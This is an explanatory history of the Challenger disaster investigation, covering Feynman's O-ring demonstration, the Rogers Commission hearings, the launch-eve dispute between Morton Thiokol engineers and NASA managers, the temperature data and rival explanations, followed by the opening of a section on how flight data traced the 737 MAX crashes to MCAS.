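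Kutyna later said that he had got the information from Ride. In his account to Popular Mechanics, quoted in the emptysqua.re blog post *Who Discovered Why The Challenger Exploded?*, Ride was walking beside him, looking straight ahead, when she silently handed him a NASA document with columns for temperature and O-ring resilience. He believed she trusted him not to expose her or the NASA employees who had given it to her. He kept her role secret until after her death in 2012.

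Kutyna's story therefore rests on his own memory, and the account of the telephone call rests on his friend's. The transcript of 10 February is consistent with both accounts. Ride asked whether there were memos about launching with O-rings at low temperatures, Kutyna asked how cold the O-rings had been on Challenger, and Feynman asked how quickly the rubber sprang back. If Kutyna's memory is right, Ride may have been trying to get NASA to officially produce what she had already seen, but that is a guess.

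emptysqua.re goes too far in concluding that Ride discovered why Challenger was lost. Morton Thiokol had already tested the rubber in the cold, and its engineers had used the results on the night before the launch. Ride's part, on Kutyna's account, was to get this knowledge to someone who could use it without losing a job at NASA. Feynman noticed the same advantage in himself. He wrote to his wife that nearly everyone else on the commission had a connection that made them vulnerable.

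NASA answered Feynman's question about the rubber with figures for how far it recovered over hours, but he had asked about fractions of a second. Over dinner on Monday he noticed his glass of ice water and realised he could test the rubber himself. Graham remembered that NASA's model of the joint contained two pieces of real O-ring. On Tuesday morning Feynman bought tools at a hardware store, took the model apart in Graham's office and tried the experiment before the hearing. During the session he kept wanting to begin, and Kutyna, sitting next to him, told him when to start.

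He squeezed the rubber in a clamp, cooled it in the water and released it. It did not spring back for at least a few seconds. He concluded, according to the speech archive Speakola, "I believe that has some significance for our problem."

The demonstration showed that the material did not spring back at 32°F, slightly warmer than investigators later estimated for the failed part of the joint. It could not show that this was why the seal failed, because Feynman's glass did not reproduce the gas pressure, the putty or the metal gap that opened within a fraction of a second. Feynman called the cold "very likely a partial cause". Nautilus' *How Richard Feynman Found the Root of the Challenger Disaster* gives him more credit in its title, although the article mentions that the engineers had warned NASA before the launch.

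People watching on 11 February saw a physicist show why cold O-rings were dangerous, but they did not know that engineers had given NASA the same reason to delay the launch two weeks earlier.

### From closed sessions to the radio

The commission first heard the Morton Thiokol engineers and managers on Friday 14 February, in a closed session at Kennedy. Rogers said at the start that he would not put the witnesses under oath, but he soon changed his mind because NASA's witnesses had been sworn in and the difference might "look a little odd". He asked for any notes of the call and any impounded documents. Eugene Covert, an aeronautics professor on the commission, suggested comparing the notes to see whether the people who took them had "all attended the same meeting".

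By Friday, Mulloy's account had changed. On Monday he had said Morton Thiokol pointed out that the launch would be outside its experience. Now, with nine Thiokol people in the room, he said the company's head of engineering had recommended not launching below 53°F, and that its booster manager, Joseph Kilminster, had said he could not recommend a launch. McDonald testified that NASA had pressured the company. Boisjoly told the commissioners about a memo he had written six months before the accident, warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Feynman understood from the session that the engineers had never changed their minds.

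The next day Rogers publicly asked NASA to take the people involved in the launch decision off its investigation. Two of them had conflicts of interest. Moore was chairing NASA's accident task force, and on the afternoon before the launch he had helped run the meeting that decided to try again the next morning. Mulloy, who had questioned Morton Thiokol's advice, had been the main person explaining the joint to the commission. The public learned from Rogers's announcement that something had gone wrong with the decision, but not what the engineers had said. Only fragments of the closed testimony leaked.

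Two reporters from NPR, the American public radio network, got the rest of the story. On 19 February Boisjoly talked to Daniel Zwerdling in a hotel room in Huntsville, Alabama, near Marshall. Ebeling talked to Zwerdling's colleague at home in Utah. Both engineers were afraid of losing their jobs and refused to be recorded or named, but they let the reporters use what they said. NPR broadcast two stories the next morning. Listeners learned that Mulloy had asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

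The reporter who interviewed Ebeling wrote in a Michigan Public article that the two men gave matching accounts while about 1,700 miles apart. That made it less likely that either had misremembered the call. However, they had been on the same side of the argument and had had three weeks to talk to each other. Mulloy's later evidence therefore matters more. He did not deny the remark about April, but denied that he had been applying pressure.

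On 21 February the Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* reported that the engineers would testify in public the following week. The commission had known of the disagreement since Monday 10 February, but the newspaper wrote that it had first surfaced at the closed session on Friday 14 February.

### The public hearings

McDonald was the first witness on 25 February, according to the contents list of the hearings of the presidential commission, which became known as the Rogers Commission (1986). Jerry Mason, Morton Thiokol's senior manager on the call, testified next, followed by Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson. McDonald had kept notes of 27 January, and the commission entered a typed version in its record. The commissioners had already heard much of this evidence in private, but NASA, the press and Congress could now compare the witnesses' accounts.

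Feynman questioned Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, who had changed his recommendation during the break. He asked whether Lund understood the principles of probability, then felt like an inquisitor. Rogers had told the commissioners that they had all the advantages over witnesses whose careers were at stake. Feynman went home to California for a day or two, and his name is missing from the next day's attendance list. He later wrote that someone at Marshall had told Lund to put on his "management hat", but Brian Russell, a Morton Thiokol manager who was in the room in Utah, remembers Mason saying it. Feynman's mistake matters for assigning responsibility because it attributes a Morton Thiokol executive's words to someone at NASA.

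Mulloy gave NASA's side on 26 February. According to the commission's transcript, he complained that the company's witnesses and the media had given an impression that "at best may be misleading", and Rogers told him to take as long as he liked. Mulloy said he tested the reasoning behind any contractor's recommendation.

On 27 February Rogers asked four senior officials, including the launch director and the director of Kennedy, whether they had known before liftoff that Morton Thiokol had objected. All four said no, because managers at Marshall had told them only that the boosters were ready. Until then the story had been about a company overruling its engineers, but the testimony showed that the people with final authority over the launch had not known of the dispute.

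The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that Rogers called the process "clearly flawed" and that NASA officials denied this the following day. Rogers also criticised the agency for disregarding a warning from a second manufacturer. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had worried about ice on the launch pad. Rocco Petrone, the head of its shuttle division, testified that he had told NASA that Rockwell could not assure a safe flight. On 10 February Moore had told the commission that, to his knowledge, he had received no call from Rockwell's management. Rogers had suggested that NASA check with the company so that nobody would be surprised again.

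Rogers both helped and hindered the investigation during these weeks. He slowed Feynman down, praised NASA's openness the day after learning how much Mulloy had left out, and kept the Morton Thiokol testimony behind closed doors until NPR had broadcast its substance. He also pressed witnesses about Cook's memo and asked the question that exposed the gap in NASA's chain of command. He was cautious partly to protect NASA, but also because he wanted first-hand witnesses and thought it unfair to question people in public before the commission knew the facts. That preparation probably improved the late February hearings, but it is less clear that the public needed to wait 10 days to hear that the engineers had objected at all.

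Rogers's attitude to Feynman also changed. He had preferred that Feynman not stay on at Kennedy after the commission's visit. But when Senator Ernest Hollings complained that the commission needed "gumshoes" who would eat lunch with the shuttle workers, Rogers replied that its Nobel prizewinner was doing exactly that. Feynman does not date the exchange, but it probably took place at the 18 February hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Space Shuttle Accident* (1986).

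### Feynman's appendix

Feynman wanted to know whether managers and engineers disagreed only about the boosters or about the shuttle in general. At Marshall, a range safety officer named Ulian told him about an argument over whether the shuttle needed explosive charges to destroy it if it went off course. About 1 in 25 earlier rockets had failed, and Ulian estimated the shuttle's chance of failure at about 1 in 100. NASA's senior managers had told him it was 1 in 100,000 and the charges were unnecessary.

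Feynman then asked three engineers and Lovingood, the manager who had testified on 6 February, to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote roughly 1 in 200. Lovingood first described how NASA studied reliability and, when Feynman pressed him, gave 1 in 100,000.

Four slips of paper are a small sample, and the engineers' figure covered only the engines. But Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, which makes the managers' figure very hard to believe. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights is about 1 in 4,000 if the risk per flight is 1 in 100,000, and about 22 per cent if it is 1 in 100. Feynman also found that engineers had gradually accepted cracked turbine blades and other engine faults, much as they had accepted damaged O-rings. The managers and engineers responsible for the flight software, by contrast, communicated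 well and had not relaxed their standards.

Feynman wrote this up for the other commissioners and sent it to Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, who said he would show it to everyone. Weeks later Feynman discovered that Ride and the others had never seen it. Keel said he had meant everyone on the staff, but the staff hadn't seen it either. The commissioners liked Feynman's report when they read it, but they were busy correcting the wording of their main text and never discussed where his report belonged. Feynman agreed to make it an appendix, which the commission planned to issue after the main report. Keel then crossed out whole sections, saying they repeated the main report.

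The quarrel became worse when Rogers proposed a tenth recommendation after the last meeting, strongly urging the government and the nation to continue supporting NASA. Feynman objected that the commission had never studied the question. The proposal reminded him of a NASA chart on the O-rings that listed the lack of a good backup seal as "most critical" and then concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Rogers told him the other members had all agreed by telephone. Feynman rang three of them, and two had not heard of the recommendation.

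Feynman sent Rogers a telegram asking him to take Feynman's name off the report unless Rogers dropped the recommendation to support NASA and published Feynman's appendix uncut. Rogers and Keel chose Kutyna to change Feynman's mind, not knowing that Kutyna agreed with him. The commission replaced the recommendation with a closing thought that only "urges" support for NASA, and it included the appendix.

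Nearly all of this comes from Feynman, who told it as a comic story with himself as the innocent. He also called Rogers "a wonderful man" and admitted that he had been a problem for him. Feynman's memory for dates was imperfect. He placed the ceremony at which President Reagan received the report on a Thursday, but the Reagan Library (1986) dates it to 9 June, a Monday.

### What happened to the witnesses

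Morton Thiokol demoted and sidelined McDonald after he spoke out. In response, members of Congress vowed that the company would never receive another NASA contract if it punished him or the other engineers. With its $800 million booster contract up for renewal that year, the company relented and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, work he later called "the best therapy in the world".

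The company told Congress that it had advised its employees to speak the truth. That may well be true of their testimony to the commission, but the company had forbidden them to talk to the public, and McDonald's demotion showed the others that they might be punished for speaking candidly. McDonald regained his standing because politicians with power over the company's income took an interest in him.

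Boisjoly repeated his objections before the House Committee on Science and Technology in June 1986. He blamed Morton Thiokol and NASA, and later became a prominent speaker on engineering ethics. In 1987 he said he had no regrets, because he had been "talking to the people that had the power to stop the launch". Ebeling felt guilty for 30 years and thought he should have done more.

In January 2026, Russell described a different regret in an interview for the Philadelphia Inquirer article. When the call resumed and Kilminster gave the company's approval, Russell did not tell the NASA managers that the engineers still disagreed. He then had to send the fax approving the launch. "Why didn't I speak up?" he asked in the interview. He thought he had felt too intimidated to challenge a decision his managers had made.

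Kilminster, now 91, told the same reporter that NASA's insistence had not made him change his recommendation. He said he would have opposed the launch if he had known how long the shuttle's tank had been venting very cold oxygen, which he believes made the O-rings much colder than the surrounding air. The figures from 1986 do not support his explanation very well. His own company had estimated before the launch that the O-rings would be at 26 to 29°F, and investigators later estimated that the part of the joint that failed was at about 28°F.

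## Why a known fault in the booster joint did not stop the launch

Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the booster joint unacceptable in 1977, four years before the shuttle first flew. By January 1986 NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights and found burned, sooted or heated O-rings in the field joints on seven of those flights. Several people on the call the night before the launch, including some who argued against launching, had for years judged such damage tolerable.

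### A joint that opened under pressure

NASA gave Thiokol, later Morton Thiokol, the booster contract in 1973, mainly because the company promised the lowest costs. The agency's evaluators ranked Thiokol's design last of four, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. However, they liked the double O-ring, which let workers check a joint for leaks by pumping air between the two rings.

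The company had adapted the joint from the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket, but the differences between the two joints turned out to matter. In a Titan joint, the insulation on the two segments fitted tightly together and took much of the load off the single O-ring, while the shuttle's joint had only putty between the segments' insulation. The shuttle joint's steel tongue was also longer, to make room for a second O-ring, so it bent more easily.

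In 1977 the company used water to pressurize a motor case to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch at the first O-ring. The company reported the opening to Marshall but did not expect it to cause significant trouble, and planned no further tests of it.

Marshall's engineers took it much more seriously. Leon Ray recommended a redesign that October and then drafted two memos, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The second reported that the backup O-ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. The commission found no reply to Miller, and Morton Thiokol apparently never received either memo. George Hardy, who then managed the booster project, received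 a copy of the second. Seven years later he was one of the senior NASA managers on the launch-eve call.

Ray also visited two O-ring manufacturers in February 1979. Officials at one thought NASA was asking the ring to do more than it was designed for, and suggested a different type of seal. The following year, a committee reviewing the shuttle before its first flight asked for full-scale motor firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F. NASA answered that its existing and planned tests were enough.

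NASA classified each part of the shuttle by what would happen if it failed. In November 1980 it put the joint in category 1R, meaning that a failure could destroy the vehicle but that a backup existed. But according to the same entry, nobody knew whether the backup, a second O-ring, would seal once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall removed the R, so the joint was no longer classed as having a backup, and listed the effect of a leak as "Loss of mission, vehicle and crew".

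NASA's rules required a backup, so the shuttle now needed a waiver to fly. Michael Weeks signed it at headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. He told the commission that people in the programme had regarded the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

Hardy, Lawrence Mulloy and Judson Lovingood, three of the Marshall managers most closely involved, still believed that the second O-ring would work unless the parts fit together as badly as the tolerances allowed. Neither the new entry nor the waiver included that qualification. The Morton Thiokol engineer who had written the case for flying on a single seal told investigators he had thought the joint was "already 1R". Some documents tracking O-ring damage still used the old category years later.

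### How damage became acceptable

The first burned O-ring came back from the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. It had lost 0.053 inch, which remained the deepest erosion found in any field joint. The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. But Marshall left the damage out of its problem-tracking system, and nobody mentioned it at the headquarters review for the next flight.

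After mission 41-B, in February 1984, engineers found erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, where the nozzle meets the motor. This time Morton Thiokol argued for flying with it. The company calculated that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In the laboratory, an O-ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor. The margin over the calculated worst case was about five per cent, though later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inch. Marshall's problem report recorded "Remedial action-none required".

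The argument was weak because it assumed the O-ring had already sealed. Gas flowing past a ring that is still moving into place burns it much faster. Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's seal specialists, called this process a race between erosion and sealing.

The booster joint seals came close to failing on mission 51-C, launched on 24 January 1985. The O-rings were at 53°F, the coldest of any flight before the Challenger disaster. Hot gas got past the first O-ring in two field joints and heated the second O-ring in one of them. Boisjoly found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal". At the next flight review, Morton Thiokol named low temperature as a factor for the first time, and concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable".

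Its engineers then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart at roughly the speed of the opening joint. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. The results showed that nobody could count on an unpressurised backup O-ring to follow the metal. They did not show that a first O-ring would leak at 75°F, because the test had no gas pressure behind the ring.

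In June 1985 technicians took apart a nozzle joint from mission 51-B, which had flown in April. The first O-ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed, and the second had burned too. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, this meant the shuttle could not fly until someone resolved the problem or showed why it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

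Mulloy put no constraint on the field joints. Sally Ride later suggested to him that if the prediction had failed for the nozzle, he should have doubted it for the field joint too. He replied that the nozzle ring had been out of position from the start and that a leak check at 100 psi had failed to reveal this. Workers already checked the field joints at 200 psi. He did not address the possibility that cold would keep a properly seated ring from sealing in time.

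In his memo of 31 July, Boisjoly told Robert Lund that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. He asked for a dedicated repair team. The company formed one, but in October Bob Ebeling began a progress report with the word "HELP!" because other departments kept delaying the team's work. Ebeling had come to think that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but he told the commission that he had not said so "to the right people."

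In December, Marshall asked the company to clear long-standing problems off the tracking list. Brian Russell and Allan McDonald, who both opposed the launch a few weeks later, requested closure of the O-ring problem while the repair work was still going on. When William Rogers later asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff logged the request on 18 December and marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch.

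Mulloy told the commission that the entry was a clerical error and that it had kept the O-rings from coming up in Challenger's reviews. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because the headquarters review took place on 15 January, eight days before the problem was marked closed. The December entry may already have kept the O-rings out of that review, but Mulloy knew about the problem himself and signed the booster's certification without mentioning it.

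### What dropped out on the way to headquarters

NASA approved each flight in stages. Contractors certified their hardware at Level IV and passed the certification to project managers such as Mulloy at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore at headquarters was at Level I.

| Occasion | What Marshall or Morton Thiokol knew | What reached Level I |
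|---|---|---|
| First erosion, November 1981 | A field-joint O-ring had lost 0.053 inch. | Nothing at the next flight's review |
| Reclassification, December 1982 | The joint had no dependable backup. | The change itself, with a request for a waiver |
| Mission 41-B, February 1984 | Gas had burned O-rings in two joints. | The erosion and the argument for accepting it |
| Mission 51-C, January 1985 | Cold had made leakage past the O-rings more likely. | One page, with no mention of temperature |
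| Mission 51-B, inspected June 1985 | A nozzle O-ring had failed, and Mulloy had imposed a launch constraint. | The failure, without the constraint |
| Challenger's review, January 1986 | The repair was unfinished. | Nothing about O-rings |

The review after 51-C shows most clearly how information was lost. Mulloy took Marshall's shuttle office an 18-page analysis whose conclusions included temperature. By the Level I review on 21 February 1985, it had shrunk to a single chart, which gave two reasons for accepting the risk: the gas acted only briefly, and there was a backup. Two years earlier, Marshall had officially stopped describing the backup as dependable.

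Headquarters still learned a great deal. In 1984, after the damage on 41-B, NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a review of how workers sealed the joints. Marshall and Morton Thiokol delivered the final response on 19 August 1985, in a briefing that listed every known case of damage. It included the contradictory chart that Feynman remembered, which described the joint's poor backup seal as critical but the shuttle as safe to fly. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. The briefing's conclusions did not mention the cold, although they called for more hot and cold tests.

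Aldrich did not get even that information. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Marshall and headquarters had dealt with each other directly, bypassing his office. The money for new motor casings to test an improved joint also did not go through him. Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and whatever the intent, that alone meant it filed none of the reports that would have alerted Aldrich to each case.

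### The argument on 27 January

Lawrence Wear, a manager at Marshall, first raised the subject of the cold. At about 1 p.m., after high winds had stopped that day's launch, he asked a Morton Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried about the forecast, given what it had reported after 51-C. The colleague telephoned Utah, and Ebeling called the engineers together.

A short first conference call followed at 5:45 p.m. Lovingood thought the company was recommending a delay and suggested that Stanley Reinartz, the head of Marshall's shuttle office, alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought the engineers were only raising questions. He told the commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

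The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly argued that cold would make the rubber harder and the grease thicker, so the first O-ring would take longer to seat. He compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first O-ring then failed, it might do so too late for the second to take over. From its tests, the company believed that the second O-ring could take over if the first failed within about 170 milliseconds of ignition. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds it was less likely to work, and after that it had little chance because the joint had opened too far.

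NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could say only that the launch would be "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone then pointed out that gas had also got past O-rings on mission 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot on 51-C had been much blacker and had spread further round the joint. Lund presented the recommendation not to launch below 53°F, and Joseph Kilminster supported it.

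Mulloy's reply was stronger than his famous question about waiting until April suggests. He argued that doubts about the second seal did not change the case for flying, because NASA had accepted since 1982 that it might be flying on one. He saw nothing in the charts to show that the first seal would fail, and O-rings had sealed in tests at 30°F under the motor's rate of pressurisation. The company was also proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and had based it on a flight that had itself suffered damage.

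The 30°F tests had not used a joint that opened, as Mulloy acknowledged when Ride asked him. Hardy said he was "appalled" by the company's reasoning but would not launch against its advice. He argued that the second O-ring would be in position to seal if gas passed the first. He and Mulloy therefore defended the launch on different assumptions about the second O-ring.

Kilminster then asked for a break. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in Utah, recalled that during it the company's people discussed tests in which O-rings had sealed with 0.125 inch cut away. Those tests had taken place at ordinary temperatures, so they did not address Boisjoly's fear that the ring would fail to seal at all. His colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Boisjoly tried again with photographs of the soot. Mason then asked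 Lund to think like a manager, and the two of them, Kilminster and a fourth executive, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision among themselves.

Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He testified that Marshall had always made the company prove it was ready to fly, but that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The company could not prove that. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

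In Florida, meanwhile, McDonald was arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz over whether anyone had qualified the motor for such cold. Mulloy said the lower limit of 40°F applied to the propellant's average temperature. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold. NASA later calculated that the propellant had averaged 57°F on launch day, which was above the limit, but the joint that failed was far colder.

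At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald then gave the NASA managers three reasons to cancel: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and seas too rough for the booster recovery ships to hold their positions. They told him it was not his decision and that they would pass his concerns on as advice.

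Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. They told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of the weather at sea, and he decided to go ahead. They did not tell him about the two-hour argument over the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered it a Level III matter that had been resolved at that level.

### What the temperature record showed

On the call, the two sides compared two flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F. Both had leaked gas past an O-ring, so temperature seemed to explain little. Adding the other five flights with field-joint damage would not have helped much, since their temperatures ranged from 57°F to 70°F. The link between cold and damage appears only when the undamaged flights are included, all 16 of which launched at 66°F or above.

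Seven of the 23 flights had O-ring damage, including the four coldest, at 53, 57, 58 and 63°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights having damage would have been about 0.4 per cent, because only 35 of the 8,855 possible groups of four flights consist entirely of flights with damage.

That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because it uses a dividing line chosen after seeing the results. Also, the damage on one of the four, mission 41-C, was only a sign of heating. If 41-C counts as undamaged, the chance of at least three of the four coldest flights having damage rises to about 4 per cent. Comparing averages requires no dividing line, and it also shows that the flights with damage were colder, at about 64°F compared with 72°F for the others.

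A rival explanation for the O-ring damage was the leak check on the joints. NASA had raised the pressure of the check on the field joints from 50 psi to 100 and then, from flight 41-B onwards, to 200. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew that the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty and so lead to more burned O-rings. They accepted this because the putty could hide a faulty seal at lower pressures. In the nozzle joints, 12 per cent of flights had O-ring trouble when the check was at 50 psi, 56 per cent at 100 psi and 88 per cent at 200 psi.

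The commission wrote that over half the missions had field-joint damage once the check there reached 200 psi, but its own flight table lists only six out of 15. Sorting that table by both factors gives this result:

| Leak-check pressure | Flights at 63°F or below with field-joint damage | Flights at 66°F or above with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or 100 psi | No flights | 1 of 8 |
| 200 psi | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

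Among the warmer flights, the higher pressure made little visible difference. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the four coldest of the 15 flights checked at 200 psi would all be among the six with damage is 15 in 1,365, or about 1.1 per cent. So the temperature pattern remains when pressure is held constant. Ignoring temperature, one of the eight flights checked at lower pressure had damage, against six of the 15 checked at 200 psi, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in that direction, almost a fifth of the time.

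This does not rule out the leak check as a contributing cause. NASA never flew a cold mission with joints checked at the old, lower pressure, so it is impossible to tell from the flight record whether cold was enough by itself to cause the damage or acted partly through holes in the putty. The distinction hardly mattered for deciding whether to launch at 29°F, because Challenger's joints had also been checked at 200 psi.

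Every earlier joint had held, even the damaged ones. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate the risk of outright failure. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect and put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F at 13 per cent or more. They estimated that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. The 31°F estimate is very rough because it extends the trend to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, but even a much lower figure would have been a reason to wait for a warmer day.

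### Could a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation in *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997). With the right graph or table, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". He examined the 13 charts that Morton Thiokol faxed to NASA and found launch temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights. No chart showed damage against temperature for all the flights. The engineers had also concentrated on gas leakage, which invited the comparison with 61-A, a flight that had no erosion. Tufte scored each flight for the severity of its damage and gave 51-C 11 points and 61-A four.

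He also pointed out that two members of the commission's staff drew the graph of the seven damaged flights only after the accident. Many textbooks reproduce it as the graph that misled the managers, and Dalal and his colleagues gave it a central role in the decision. The evidence presented on the actual call was even more limited.

Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, argued that Tufte had accused the engineers of failing to display data they did not have. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and much other information in September 1985 and had received none of it. The engineers focused on leakage because they feared that a cold O-ring would never seal, and a seal can fail that way without first showing much erosion. They chose 53°F as the minimum launch temperature because NASA had already rejected the broader case for stopping flights until the joint was repaired,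 in August 1985, so they could only advise against launching in colder conditions than on any previous flight.

The reply is convincing about the purpose of the argument, and it makes Tufte's harsher remarks, such as that the chartmakers "didn't quite know what they were doing," look unfair. It is weaker on the flight history. Robison and colleagues count nine successful launches between the second flight and August 1984. That count leaves out the erosion on 41-B, at 57°F, and the heating on 41-C, at 63°F, two of the four cold flights. Without these two cases, the damage looks more random than it was. Robison and colleagues also place the 0.171-inch nozzle erosion on 61-A, but the commission's records put it on 51-B.

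Tufte's critics accuse him of mixing air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ a lot. On 51-C, the air had warmed to 64°F while the rings were still at 53°F. But the commission's table, one of the sources behind his graph, labels the whole column as joint temperatures, so any mistake began there. Tufte also used a 1988 review by the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, which had worked through the pre-Challenger O-rings as an example of trend analysis.

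NASA's managers receive rather little criticism in this exchange. They demanded numbers from Boisjoly even though their own agency had the records of every launch. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had analysed damage against temperature. Tufte's confidence that a good graph would have settled the matter seems too strong, because managers who discounted a blackened joint at 53°F could also have called a trend based on four cold flights inconclusive. But the graph would have answered their best objection, that the O-rings had also leaked on a warm day.

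### Rival explanations

The commission blamed failed communication above all. It concluded that the people with authority to stop the launch did not know what the engineers knew, because Marshall tended to keep serious problems internal instead of reporting them to higher management. William Lucas, Marshall's director, and the launch director both testified that fuller information would have changed their position, but they said this after seven people had died, when it would have been very difficult to say anything else.

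The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed much of the same evidence but disagreed about the underlying cause. It concluded that information about the joint had reached every level of management, and that the fundamental failure was years of poor technical judgement by senior people at NASA and its contractor. As Tufte quotes it, the committee traced the launch decision to "a faulty engineering analysis" of the seal, which better communication would only have passed on to more people.

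Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring, the historians of the Marshall center, also challenged the commission's account in *Power to Explore* (1999). They argued that Marshall's staff had reported the joint's problems more openly than the commission acknowledged, and had sincerely but wrongly believed it was safe. NASA published their book, which calls for some caution, but the 1983 waiver, the 1984 review and the August 1985 briefing all support their account.

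In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation of why capable engineers kept misjudging the same joint. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure. Each time damage appeared, engineers analysed it, found a reason to accept it and flew again, then treated the safe return as evidence that slightly more damage was acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers who later opposed the launch had taken part in it too. Boisjoly told the commission that the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly", and McDonald had signed the request to close the problem.

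Robert Allinson, a philosopher who writes on management ethics, thinks that such an account excuses individuals too easily. In *Saving Human Lives* (2005), he holds particular managers responsible for the decision to launch. They had a document listing the loss of the crew as the effect of a leak, and their own specialists were telling them not to fly. On this view, a gradual shift in standards may explain why the shuttle was still flying in 1985, but it does not explain the launch decision, because by the evening of 27 January 1986 the engineers no longer accepted those standards and had told the managers so.

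The August 1985 briefing is the best test of the commission's theory against the House committee's. Headquarters heard that the joint was dangerous and lacked a good backup, and it kept the shuttle flying. This favours the House committee's theory, at least for the general fault. The commission has the stronger case on the danger of cold, which Marshall had dropped from the one page sent up in February 1985 and which was missing from the August conclusions.

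It is less certain that the top managers would have acted on a warning about the cold. They had some indication on launch morning that Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, was worried about ice, and they launched anyway. The commission thought they had not clearly understood Rockwell's concern. A flat recommendation not to launch, coming from the company that made the boosters, would have been harder to misunderstand, and Hardy had said on the call that he would not override one.

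Deciding between Vaughan's and Allinson's accounts depends largely on whether NASA changed its standards that night. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof had been reversed, but Hardy saw nothing unusual in the discussion. Russell, who was in the room in Utah and opposed the launch, later described it as "very much like a Flight Readiness Review", a remark Robison and colleagues quote from Vaughan's book. His description implies that Marshall treated this weak argument like any other, and that the fault lay in a procedure that could not handle a well-founded worry not backed by numbers. Boisjoly and Lund's testimony implies instead that the managers abandoned their own procedure when it would have delayed a launch.

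The commission concluded that Morton Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". The motive is plausible, because Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor if the company didn't fix the joint. But the managers involved denied it, and no document from the night of the decision mentions the contract.

Nothing in the record suggests that Mulloy or Mason expected the joint to fail. Allinson's charge does not depend on their having expected it, since managers can be culpable for a risk they honestly underestimate if they had good reason to know better. The charge is strongest against the four executives who set aside their engineers' advice without any new evidence about cold O-rings, and against Mulloy and Reinartz, who discussed parachutes with Aldrich by telephone half an hour after the argument ended but did not tell him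 about it.

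## How flight data traced the 737 MAX crashes to one sensor and MCAS

Divers recovered Lion Air 610's flight data recorder three days after the crash, and its cockpit voice recorder in January 2019. Neither had a channel for MCAS, so investigators had to identify the system by its effects on the horizontal tail. Pilots and computers adjust the angle of the tail, or "trim" the aircraft, so that pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

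The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau later listed the signs that MCAS was active. One was a five-second pause after a pilot's trim input. Another was that the flight control computer trimmed the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second with the flaps up, a rate meant for flight with the flaps down.

### Lion Air 610

The left and right angle-of-attack readings already differed by about 21° while flight 610 was accelerating down the runway, and the gap lasted until the recording ended, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). As the nose wheel lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the warning that the wing is close to stalling. The shaking continued for most of the flight.

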